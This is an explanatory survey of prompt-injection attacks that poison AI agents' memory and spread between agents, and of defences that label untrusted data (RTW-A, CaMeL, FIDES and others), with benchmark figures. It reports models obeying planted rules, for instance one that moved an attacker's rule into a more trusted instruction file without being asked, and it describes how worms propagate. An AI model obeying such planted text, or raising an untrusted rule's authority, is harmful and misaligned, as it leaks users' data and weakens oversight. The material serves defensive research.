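Amazon told Unit 42 that customers can easily prevent such attacks by turning on existing Bedrock features, particularly the Guardrails policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 does not call the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock, and agrees that Guardrails and Bedrock's default check on user input can stop it, but reports no test with either feature switched on. The check on user input looks weak here because the user typed only an ordinary request to read a link. Unit 42 gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

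### How often stored text leads to action

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured each step from storage to action. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna 93 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging, with 3 to 35 tasks in each series. Every task started with a fresh context, and one of five open-source memory systems carried information from one task to the next. The researchers added hostile text to a single tool result in the first task and did not intervene after that.

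In the table, "stored" is the share of series in which some form of the text entered memory. The other columns are shares of all later tasks. For the last column, another model had revised the text repeatedly to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Acted on, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
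| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti stored the hostile text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It keeps a full record of each session but answers queries with short facts about how people and things are related, and these facts can omit the hostile text. The lower retrieval rate is a side effect of this retrieval method, not a security feature.

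The hostile text also multiplied in memory, because when an agent acted on it, the memory system saved a record of that task, which could contain the instruction again. With the revised texts, these later records appeared in about half of the tasks that retrieved hostile text, averaged across the five systems.

The attack worked less well when the agent's memory was fuller, much as Morris II would work less well in a larger mailbox. In another experiment, the researchers filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before a mixed series of tasks. The agent then acted on the hostile text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta.

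Tests on finished products have given different results for how easily outside text gets into memory. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested the personal agent OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, both running on DeepSeek and Qwen models. A user asked each agent to answer a question from a document that also contained a hostile rule, such as adding an outsider to every new calendar event. OpenClaw saved the rule in 74% of trials and Claude Code in 67%. In tests of the stored rules, OpenClaw leaked data in a new session in 56% of trials and Claude Code in 82%. If the two steps are independent, the whole attack would succeed about 41% of the time on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code.

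The agents saved the rule in more than 90% of trials when the document was plain text, but in only 48% to 67% when it was an image or a PDF. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text enters the task directly, while the other formats arrive through a tool call and are more likely to be treated as untrusted. The Model Spec similarly distinguishes text pasted into a user's message from text returned by a tool.

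*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each running its maker's own models, and found it difficult to get an agent to overwrite its memory files with outside text. The models may explain this, but the files also differed. Huang and colleagues targeted notes that the agent keeps for itself, whereas *Bad Memory* targeted files of standing instructions and preferences.

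Researchers planted hostile rules directly in the files that agents read as instructions and ran each test ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never obeyed a rule to add code that prints the user's private key. But when a rule called for an outdated software package with known security flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 installed it in 90% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 80%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and in all second sessions, apparently because it found its earlier code in the project and copied the approach. Opus 4.7 refused to follow the rule every time but never deleted it, so a weaker model that the user switched to later would still load it. GPT-5.2 didn't install the package, but without being asked, it moved the attacker's rule from a preferences file to the project's main instruction file. That file is the most trusted in the workspace, so the move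 gave the rule more authority.

### Write, read, act

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the danger as three events in a fixed order:

$$W^{\tau}(f) \prec R^{\uparrow}(f) \prec A^{H}$$

The symbol $\prec$ means "comes before". $W^{\tau}$ is a tainted write, which puts text that an attacker may have influenced into the file $f$. $R^{\uparrow}$ is an exposed read, in which the file's content reaches the model or another component that decides what the agent does. $A^{H}$ is a high-risk action, such as sending a message, running a program or changing a file that loads automatically. In the Bedrock demonstration, the tainted write stored the summary, the exposed read returned it in the new session's prompt, and the high-risk action was the web request that leaked the booking.

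An agent may read a file weeks after writing it, so a filter that checks one conversation turn at a time can miss the connection. A read is harmless in this scheme if the model never receives the text, as when a program opens the file to check its format and reports only whether it is valid.

Zha and Wang wrote a program that scans an agent's source code for stored files that end up in the model's input. It found 31 such files that the agent could write to in three open-source agent frameworks (11, 12 and 8). The frameworks load 26 into a user message and 5 into the system prompt. Models followed hostile text more often when it came from a user message, although Zha and Wang give no rates. They suggest that models treat user messages as direct commands and give extra weight to text near the end of the input.

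One attack targets a task list that an agent's software loads on a timer to check for due work. An attacker posts a message in a chat channel, and an agent that reads the channel copies the text into its task list. When the software next loads the list, the agent follows the instructions in the text and posts the text in a shared channel, where another agent reads it. Unlike Morris II, the attack requires no human action after the attacker's first message.

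The attack infected three agents in a row in each framework, and three in a chain that crossed from one framework to another. In another test, an infected agent that could only use files and messages passed the text to an agent that could run programs, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions.

These results show that such a worm can work, but not how often it would. Zha and Wang withhold the frameworks' names, the files and the attack texts while the developers prepare fixes. They don't state how many attempts they made or how long the spread took. They report 100% success on the two models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both are several generations old. Matsuoka found no public incident up to August 2026 that combined a dormant instruction, a later trigger and destructive action.

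### Which permissions stop persistence and which stop spread

Zha and Wang also switched off permissions in one of the frameworks to see what would stop the worm.

| Permissions | Worm survives in the agent's files | Worm spreads to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No file writing | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

The worm still spread without file writing, because an agent can repeat a hostile message that is still in its context. A defence that protects only files would not block this route. Removing both permissions stopped the worm completely but, as Zha and Wang point out, also prevented the agent from doing its normal work. Permissions cannot block hostile notes without also blocking useful ones.

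### How RTW-A breaks the sequence

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, is a set of rules for the software around the model. It interrupts the sequence at a different point for each kind of material.

| Material | Rule |
|---|---|
| Files that define the agent's identity and policies | The agent cannot change them, and an administrator updates them with a signature |
| Ordinary working files | The model cannot read a tainted file while the agent's high-risk powers are active |
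| Long-term memory | Only short, typed entries that pass a check by ordinary code load automatically |
| Emails, web pages and other agents' messages | The model can read them, but the agent then loses its high-risk powers |

The rule for working files is

$$\text{Tainted}(f) \land R^{\uparrow}(f) \land \text{HighCap} \Rightarrow \text{deny}$$

where HighCap means that the agent can currently take high-risk actions. The rule for outside material is

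$$\text{Contaminated}(\mathcal{L}) \land A^{H} \Rightarrow \text{deny} \lor \text{guard}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the state of the model's context, which becomes contaminated once the model reads anything untrusted. "Guard" means the action needs approval. A contaminated agent can still summarise, sort and analyse, and it can write ordinary files, which the software then labels as tainted. The restrictions on the agent end when the software starts a fresh context or something other than the model clears the label.

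The model can only propose entries for long-term memory. The software moves an entry into trusted memory if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, applies to a permitted range of tasks, carries little authority and expires soon enough. Free-form instructions about future behaviour fail the format check. The summary in the Bedrock demonstration would probably have failed it too, because a fixed format has no place for an invented topic full of instructions.

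### An allowed trace and a denied trace

Zha and Wang define safety for a file by the order of the operations on it. They list the exposed reads of a file $f$ and the writes that may carry outside influence, and leave out everything else. The resulting trace is safe if

$$\pi_f(T) \in (R_f^{\uparrow})^{*}\, W_f^{*}$$

The trace $T$ is everything the agent does, $\pi_f(T)$ is the part of $T$ that concerns $f$, and an asterisk means "zero or more times". Every exposed read must therefore come before the first tainted write.

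Suppose the email assistant keeps a file of notes on suppliers. On Monday it reads the notes twice, then reads an email from a supplier and adds two lines to the file. The trace is $R\,R\,W\,W$, which is allowed. On Tuesday the employee asks it to email the supplier, and the assistant tries to open the notes again. The trace becomes $R\,R\,W\,W\,R$, so the software refuses the last read, even if the lines added on Monday contain only a new telephone number and no attack.

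The forbidden order, writing something down and reading it later, is the normal way to use notes. The rule the software applies at run time is less strict, because it blocks Tuesday's read only while the assistant's high-risk powers are active. With those powers off, the assistant can open the notes and tell the employee what they contain, but it can't send the email.

Zha and Wang present the run-time rule as a way to enforce the trace rule, but the run-time rule permits $R\,R\,W\,W\,R$ when the agent's powers are off. Their proof relies on the stricter trace rule. The gap seems repairable if an agent that has read a tainted file cannot regain its powers while the file's text is still in its context.

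### What the theorem assumes

According to the theorem, attacker-controlled content cannot complete the write, read, act sequence under RTW-A, however many agents or files are involved. The proof has two cases. If the text returns through a file, the software refuses the read. If it arrives directly from outside, the model reads it, but the agent can no longer act on it.

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the software controls every exposed read and every high-risk action, labels everything a contaminated model writes, and keeps those labels across sessions even if someone renames a file. It also assumes that the system starts from files known to be clean and that the model can never clear a label itself. The theorem is useful as a specification of what a safe agent needs, but it cannot show that any real system meets these conditions.

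An attack on Claude Code shows how a script can change an agent's memory files without going through the agent. Researchers at Cisco had a user ask Claude Code to set up a code project and approve the installation of its packages. A script in one package then overwrote the memory files of all the user's projects. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of such files into its system prompt, and the poisoned agent then recommended storing secret keys in shared code. Because the script changed the files directly, software that labels only what the agent writes would still have treated them as clean. Zha and Wang acknowledge that systems with such direct file access need extra protection from the operating system.

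Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. According to Cisco, Anthropic also said that it fully trusts the user's account on the computer, including any scripts that run under it, and expects users to check the packages they install. A system using RTW-A could not trust the account in this way, because RTW-A's guarantee fails if any program can edit a memory file without changing the label.

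Labels can also be wrong from the start. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Their effect varied between assistants, and some no longer worked. Since the prompt is sent as the user's message, software that labels text by the channel it arrives through would probably mark it as trusted.

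The resulting memory looks like an ordinary preference, which is what users want an assistant to remember. The theorem also does not cover the harm, because a biased recommendation runs no program and sends no message, so it does not count as a high-risk action.

Approval is another exception to the proof, which assumes that the software always denies a high-risk action after outside reading. The rule allows such an action with approval, so the sequence is complete if a user approves a hostile message. The same happens if a check wrongly clears a label. For example, a typed memory entry could contain a false bank account number in the right format, and only the other conditions, such as the one on permitted sources, could keep it out. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing defences that check memory when it is written become much weaker against attacks less direct than plain corruption,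 such as entries that stay dormant until a certain context appears. Checking only at the time of writing may therefore not be enough, though RTW-A's check is stricter than a filter that looks for suspicious text.

### Can an agent that has read outside mail still do its job?

Zha and Wang report that RTW-A blocked all their attacks in the one framework where they tested it. They also say that agents still updated memory and sent messages "in response to authorized operations", and that the software denied only actions that completed the sequence or came after the agent read outside content.

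An email assistant takes nearly all of its actions after reading text from outside. If an employee asks it to read a message from Ben and reply, reading the message contaminates the context. Sending a reply is a high-risk action, so the software has to refuse to send it or ask for approval. The same problem arises when the assistant tries to save Ben's new address to trusted memory.

The assistant could still work in three ways. First, the employee could approve every reply, which is safe only if the employee reads each one carefully. Second, ordinary code could extract a limited piece of data from Ben's message, such as a date, and pass it to a fresh context that still has its powers. This would be enough to accept an invitation but not to answer an open question. Third, the assistant could send only messages that the employee dictates before the assistant has read anything from outside.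 Each is consistent with what Zha and Wang report, but they do not list the tasks they used, so it is unclear which one they mean.

RTW-A would affect teams of agents even more. It treats messages from other agents and documents from the user as untrusted, so an agent can't answer another agent's question without approval or a cleared label. The claim that RTW-A preserves ordinary workflows is therefore plausible for agents that rarely read anything new, but doubtful for the messaging agents that the worm attacks. Zha and Wang don't report how often RTW-A wrongly refuses actions, how many approvals it requires or how much delay it adds.

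### The measured price of distrusting memory

Motwani's *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) measured the drawbacks of a related defence. An agent worked through 60 simulated sessions as an office assistant, making payments and sending reports for invented companies. In each run, the user supplied 20 details, and another 15 genuine ones appeared only in outside documents, which also contained 30 planted hostile instructions or false values. Motwani compared an undefended memory, one that labelled each entry's source for the model, and one in which software also enforced those labels. With enforcement, the assistant could not act on an outside value until the user confirmed it.

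For each model, the table gives the share of 150 planted items that later caused a wrong action. In the enforced condition, a simulated user approved one in ten bad requests.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
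| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Four models almost always followed a visible label, but Llama mostly ignored it. With enforcement, Llama failed only on requests that the simulated user had approved. When that user approved half of the bad requests, Llama's failure rate rose to 15%.

To measure the cost, Motwani removed the planted items. Without a defence, the models completed 89% to 100% of requests correctly without involving the user. Enforcement lowered this to 86% for every model. The figure follows from the design of the test: 15 outside facts each needed one exchange with the user, among 105 requests, and

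$$1 - \frac{15}{105} \approx 0.86$$

After the user confirmed a value, the software stored it as the user's own and did not ask again. The number of confirmations therefore depends on how many different outside facts an agent relies on, not on how often it uses them.

Showing labels without enforcing them hurt careful models more. Gemini completed only 70% of requests without asking the user, because the software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject. The merged entry took the untrusted label and eventually expired, so the model asked for the same detail again. The version that enforced labels kept trusted and untrusted entries separate.

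Labels also made it possible to clean up after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items stayed in memory because the agent's notes did not record where they came from, compared with none when labels were used.

RTW-A would probably interrupt users more often than Motwani's defence, because it restricts every high-risk action after any outside reading, whereas Motwani required confirmation only when an action depended on an outside value. In Motwani's test, the simulated user always knew the right answer, and the planted texts did not adapt to the defence. An experiment by Cerruti and colleagues, which Motwani cites, suggests that defences can disrupt legitimate work much more. In that experiment, filtering memories by source reduced legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

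More precise labels could reduce this drawback. *MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) records how strongly each stored entry influenced a new one. It refuses a sensitive action only if strong links connect the action's justification to an outside source, and the agent can still recall everything else. But the guarantee holds only while every link stays above a set threshold, so an attack can lose its label if the system underestimates its influence.

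## Designs that track where generated text came from

RTW-A and Motwani's enforced labels both apply information-flow control, which long predates language models, to an agent's memory. Software outside the model records what influenced each piece of data and uses that record to determine what the data may authorise. The same technique can cover every hand-off in a pipeline. It works even if the model fails to recognise an attack or ignores a role tag, because the outside software determines what is trusted.

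### The least-trusted-input rule

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a team at Microsoft gives each piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data. When a model call with the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ produces an output $z$, the software calculates the label $\ell$ of the output as

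$$\ell(z) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means that the output takes the stricter value for each part. A single untrusted input makes the output untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the output. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

An output is never more trusted than the least trusted input to the call that produced it. Software cannot reliably determine which parts of the context shaped a model's answer, so these designs are deliberately cautious and treat all of them as if they did. Unlike a detector of copied text, this approach still works when a summariser rewords the text, because the label depends on the summariser's input.

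### The meeting pipeline, step by step

Suppose the summarising model in the meeting pipeline also reads internal project notes, which only staff may see. The rule then gives these labels:

| Data | Made from | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Voices of staff and the guest | Untrusted | Staff and the guest |
| First transcript | Recording | Untrusted | Staff and the guest |
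| Written summary | First transcript and project notes | Untrusted | Staff |
| Speech file | Written summary | Untrusted | Staff |
| Second transcript | Speech file | Untrusted | Staff |

The project notes are trusted, but they cannot make the summary trusted. Using the company's own synthetic voice cannot do so either, because the text given to the synthesiser was untrusted.

Costa and colleagues use two basic policies to restrict how labelled data is used. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and all the details of the action came from trusted data. The second lets the software send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

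An employee may play the briefing, because playing it is not a consequential action and staff may hear everything in it. The briefing may not trigger an email, because the decision to send one would come from the untrusted second transcript. If only staff may read the price list, the guest's request also fails the second policy. An employee's request to send the list to the guest would fail that policy too, even though it would meet the first policy by coming from a trusted source.

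A company could apply the policies less strictly by requiring tools that send data to satisfy only one of the two, as in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The guest could then trigger an email to a member of staff, but not to an outsider. An employee could have the price list sent to the guest by asking for it in his own words and giving the address himself, because his request counts as trusted.

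The rule also treats the staff's own decisions as untrusted, because they come from the same recording. The company could label each speaker's words separately and summarise the guest's in a separate model call. This protection would then depend on identifying the speakers correctly, which a cloned voice might prevent.

The briefing can still contain false claims even with the labels. If the guest falsely says that the staff agreed to a discount, employees may hear that claim in the company's usual voice and act on it themselves.

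### Willison's two-model pattern

An assistant that reads untrusted text directly cannot safely take consequential actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads free text from outside. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

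Suppose a user asks for a summary of his latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. Because the privileged model sees the variable names but not their contents, an instruction in the email cannot reach it.

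Willison warns that any output from the quarantined model may carry the original attack in a new form, even after several further calls, and must not reach the privileged model. He allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets text through would undo the protection, and the text on the screen could also persuade the user to do something harmful.

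*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, identifies another weakness in the pattern. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

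### CaMeL fixes the program before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close this gap. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads any outside data. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. If an employee asks the assistant to put the next meeting from the briefing in his calendar, the program might look like this:

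```
briefing = read_file("monday_briefing")
day = ask_quarantined("When is the next meeting?", briefing, Date)
create_event("Project meeting", day)
```

The guest's request for the price list has no effect here, because no line of the program sends anything. The guest can still influence `day`, which comes from the briefing, so the interpreter tags `day` with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

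In Bob's case, the email policy would require a trusted recipient. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the system can send the message immediately if the address is already known, and otherwise ask the user.

Untrusted data may determine which branch of a program runs, but it cannot add a branch. This protects the user only if the branches are narrow. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL without policies on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the attacker's text in the file could then determine which one ran.

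Garby and colleagues also found faults in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make it count as trusted, which is serious in a system that builds prompts from earlier output. In other cases, whether the program changed a variable depended on a secret. If the program skipped the change, the variable kept its public label even though its value revealed the secret. These are faults in the software rather than the principle, but they show how much the design's security depends on the interpreter.

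LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language in which every operation passes on labels. They proved its main security properties with the proof checker Lean. The proofs cover the interpreter that calls the model, but a company still has to label its data correctly and choose sensible policies.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before CaMeL's program starts. Their software converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules such as

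$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send email} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the software shows it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. The map simplifies loops, so the check may also reject safe programs.

### FIDES lets the planner read at a price

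CaMeL's planner has to plan every step in advance, which makes a request like "deal with the action items" difficult to handle. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data, FIDES shows the planning model the trusted parts and replaces the untrusted parts with variable names. For example, the planner might see when an email arrived, but only a variable name in place of its body.

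The planner can then do one of three things. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example to send a summary to a person the user named. It can query a quarantined model about the contents. Or it can read the variable itself, but this makes its context untrusted, and the first policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

In FIDES, the assistant can process an outside email and keep its powers as long as only the quarantined model reads it, whereas in RTW-A an agent loses its powers if it reads anything from outside.

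The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. If the assistant books a doctor's appointment only after finding a certain test result, the booking reveals something about the result. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because a rule against all such indirect flows would block most useful work.

### Why three bits cannot carry a new instruction

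FIDES can also limit what the quarantined model is able to answer. Its software uses constrained decoding, which restricts the model to answers in a format that the planner has set. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so for eight options the limit is

$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the email assistant sorts each follow-up into one of eight types, such as "arrange a meeting" or "order supplies". The guest can influence which type the model picks, but he cannot add a ninth type or supply an address, because neither fits the format. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text.

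A typed output can still be false, and one false bit is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed. In an earlier example, a compliance agent wrongly approved a request by returning only a yes. A typed output is therefore safe only if every permitted answer would have acceptable consequences.

Many small answers can together carry an instruction. A hundred choices among eight options carry up to 300 bits, enough for about 60 letters, which a program could join into text. Garby and colleagues describe a similar leak in CaMeL, where a program that tries again after each refusal can reveal a secret one bit at a time. The type also has to be narrow, since a type such as "an email address" allows any address.

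Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests because most of the tasks did not need it. The argument about bits is sound, but their results do not show how effective typed outputs are in practice.

### What the designs cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, and attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

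| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded 152 times without policies and never with them, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. Attacks on FIDES succeeded 21 times without policies and never with them. The policies therefore provided the security, while hiding text in variables mainly restored some of the usefulness that the policies had removed.

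FIDES did worse on the travel tasks partly because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of these tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full benchmark run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. CaMeL had to be adapted to the paper's test set-up, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

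Garby and colleagues separated the effect of CaMeL's structure on task completion from the effect of its policies. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts without policies and 18 with them. Their own agent, RANDORI, completed 36 with enforcement always on, and 2 of 1,296 attacks against it succeeded across three models.

RANDORI did better partly because its planner may endorse data, which means marking a particular untrusted value as trusted. The planner must write each endorsement into the program before reading anything from outside, so a reviewer can see where the program makes exceptions. These exceptions still carry a risk. Both successful attacks came from a task to pay a bill as described in a file, which the attacker had replaced with his own payment request.

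### When a safe agent instructs another safe agent

A label protects a pipeline only if it stays attached to the text when it passes to the next stage. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), three agents each ran CaMeL. The user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The second agent fetched the data from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The first agent then put the resulting summary into its request to the third agent, which could send messages.

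The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their programs. But the third treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user. Its planner wrote a program that sent the summary to the colleague and emailed it to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

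If a system has multiple agents that call one another as tools, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof of this assumes only that agents can return tool results and pass them on to other tools and agents.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the next agent's planner reads, and variables, of which the planner sees only the names. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they are passed on. In the meeting pipeline, the assistant would receive an instruction such as "send the attached text to the project team" without its planner reading the text.

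The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They used five models and left CaMeL's policies off. Each figure below shows what share of 949 attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
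| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every successful attack on CaMeL used boundary laundering. The low attack success rates on AgentDojo probably understate the danger, because the benchmark's attacks are older than CaMeL and were not written to exploit the hand-offs that boundary laundering relies on.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by less than one further point. Stronger models seem better at writing a complete program in advance, so these losses may keep shrinking.

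Most of the remaining failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after the agent had read some data. In some runs, a second agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates. The first agent's program continued anyway because its planner never received the reply.

### Labels that spread to everything

The most common objection to the least-trusted-input rule is that it soon marks nearly everything an assistant handles as untrusted. The ordinary agent with labels had this problem on AgentDojo. Reading one Slack message could stop it from acting for the rest of the task, and it completed only 20% of the Slack tasks.

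These designs rely mainly on keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. This works when the user's request determines the steps, but less well when the steps depend on what the agent finds, as in about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks and 5% of its office tasks. Costa and colleagues also mention research that, like Ouyang's MemLineage, labels an answer according to the messages that seem to have influenced it. With both methods, an attack may lose its label.

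Many useful tasks require the agent to act on free text. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on such context-dependent tasks, and none combined strong protection, good task completion and speed. Defences that control the agent's actions used up to three times the usual computation or refused difficult tasks early.

Such tasks require a decision to trust a particular text. In RANDORI, the planner makes that decision before it has processed the text, while other systems ask the user.

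### Approvals that nobody reads

Willison expects users to click "OK" as fast as they can if an assistant keeps asking for approval. Companies still rely on approval in existing products. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code reads data without approval but asks before making other tool calls.

They argue that labels reduce the number of questions because the software needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. They tested this with PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES whose planner has access to the policies and tries to find a plan that complies with them. The table gives their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini. Approvals are totals across all the tasks an agent completed.

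| Agent | Approvals | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But endorsing the email makes all of it trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked. People may read each question more carefully when there are fewer of them, but a mistake can then do more damage.

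Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each agent needed and assumed that users would always answer correctly, so the experiment does not show whether people would read the questions. They leave the design of the questions to future work and suggest showing the user where the data came from.

### Labels that disappear in sound and images

Labels exist only inside the software that tracks them. If an employee plays the briefing aloud and another device records it, the new recording has no label. The label is also lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the speech file to a service that does not read labels.

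LLMbda treats values as trusted and public by default, so the software has to label everything as it enters. A company could instead treat every unlabelled file as untrusted, which is safer for a folder of recordings. That default would not work for an Amazon Echo, because the owner's commands also arrive through the microphone unlabelled.

For files that stay inside the company, the speech synthesiser's software can store the label next to the sound file and sign both together.

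Images cause a further difficulty. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner wrote a program with about 40 branches on average before seeing anything, and a quarantined model then reported what was on the screen. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the protection.

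Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because the same click can close a window or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. An attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click it as part of its approved program. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but they expect any such check to fail sometimes.

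Labels work better if the agent receives a web page as structured text. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on simulated Reddit and GitLab sites and labelled users' posts as untrusted, but not the sites' own buttons. Between 15% and 61% of the attacks succeeded against ordinary agents, while none succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks were only to upvote or comment on a post, which an agent can do without reading it.

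### Compared with filters and trained resistance

Filters and training are easier to add to an existing assistant. In the six-agent system described in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, the classifier that looked for instructions wrongly flagged only 2.3% of messages and delayed each message by 12 milliseconds. The strongest models also resist many known attacks without further protection, as GPT-5.5 did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test.

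Such results are weak evidence about attackers who adapt to the defence. Kolluri and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of this problem, *The Attacker Moves Second* (title as listed in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). Attacks written to defeat a combination of two methods that train a model to keep instructions and data apart succeeded every time. Twelve other defences of this kind failed about as easily. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition from March 2026 in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

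The designs based on labels have not faced an equivalent test here. Costa and colleagues used a fixed attack, so their finding of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. A stronger reason to trust these designs is that an attacker's text cannot change its own label, however persuasive it is. The attacker has to look for a wrong label, a loose policy or a fault in the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found such faults by studying CaMeL, but a programmer can fix them, whereas nobody knows how to make a model resist every possible wording.

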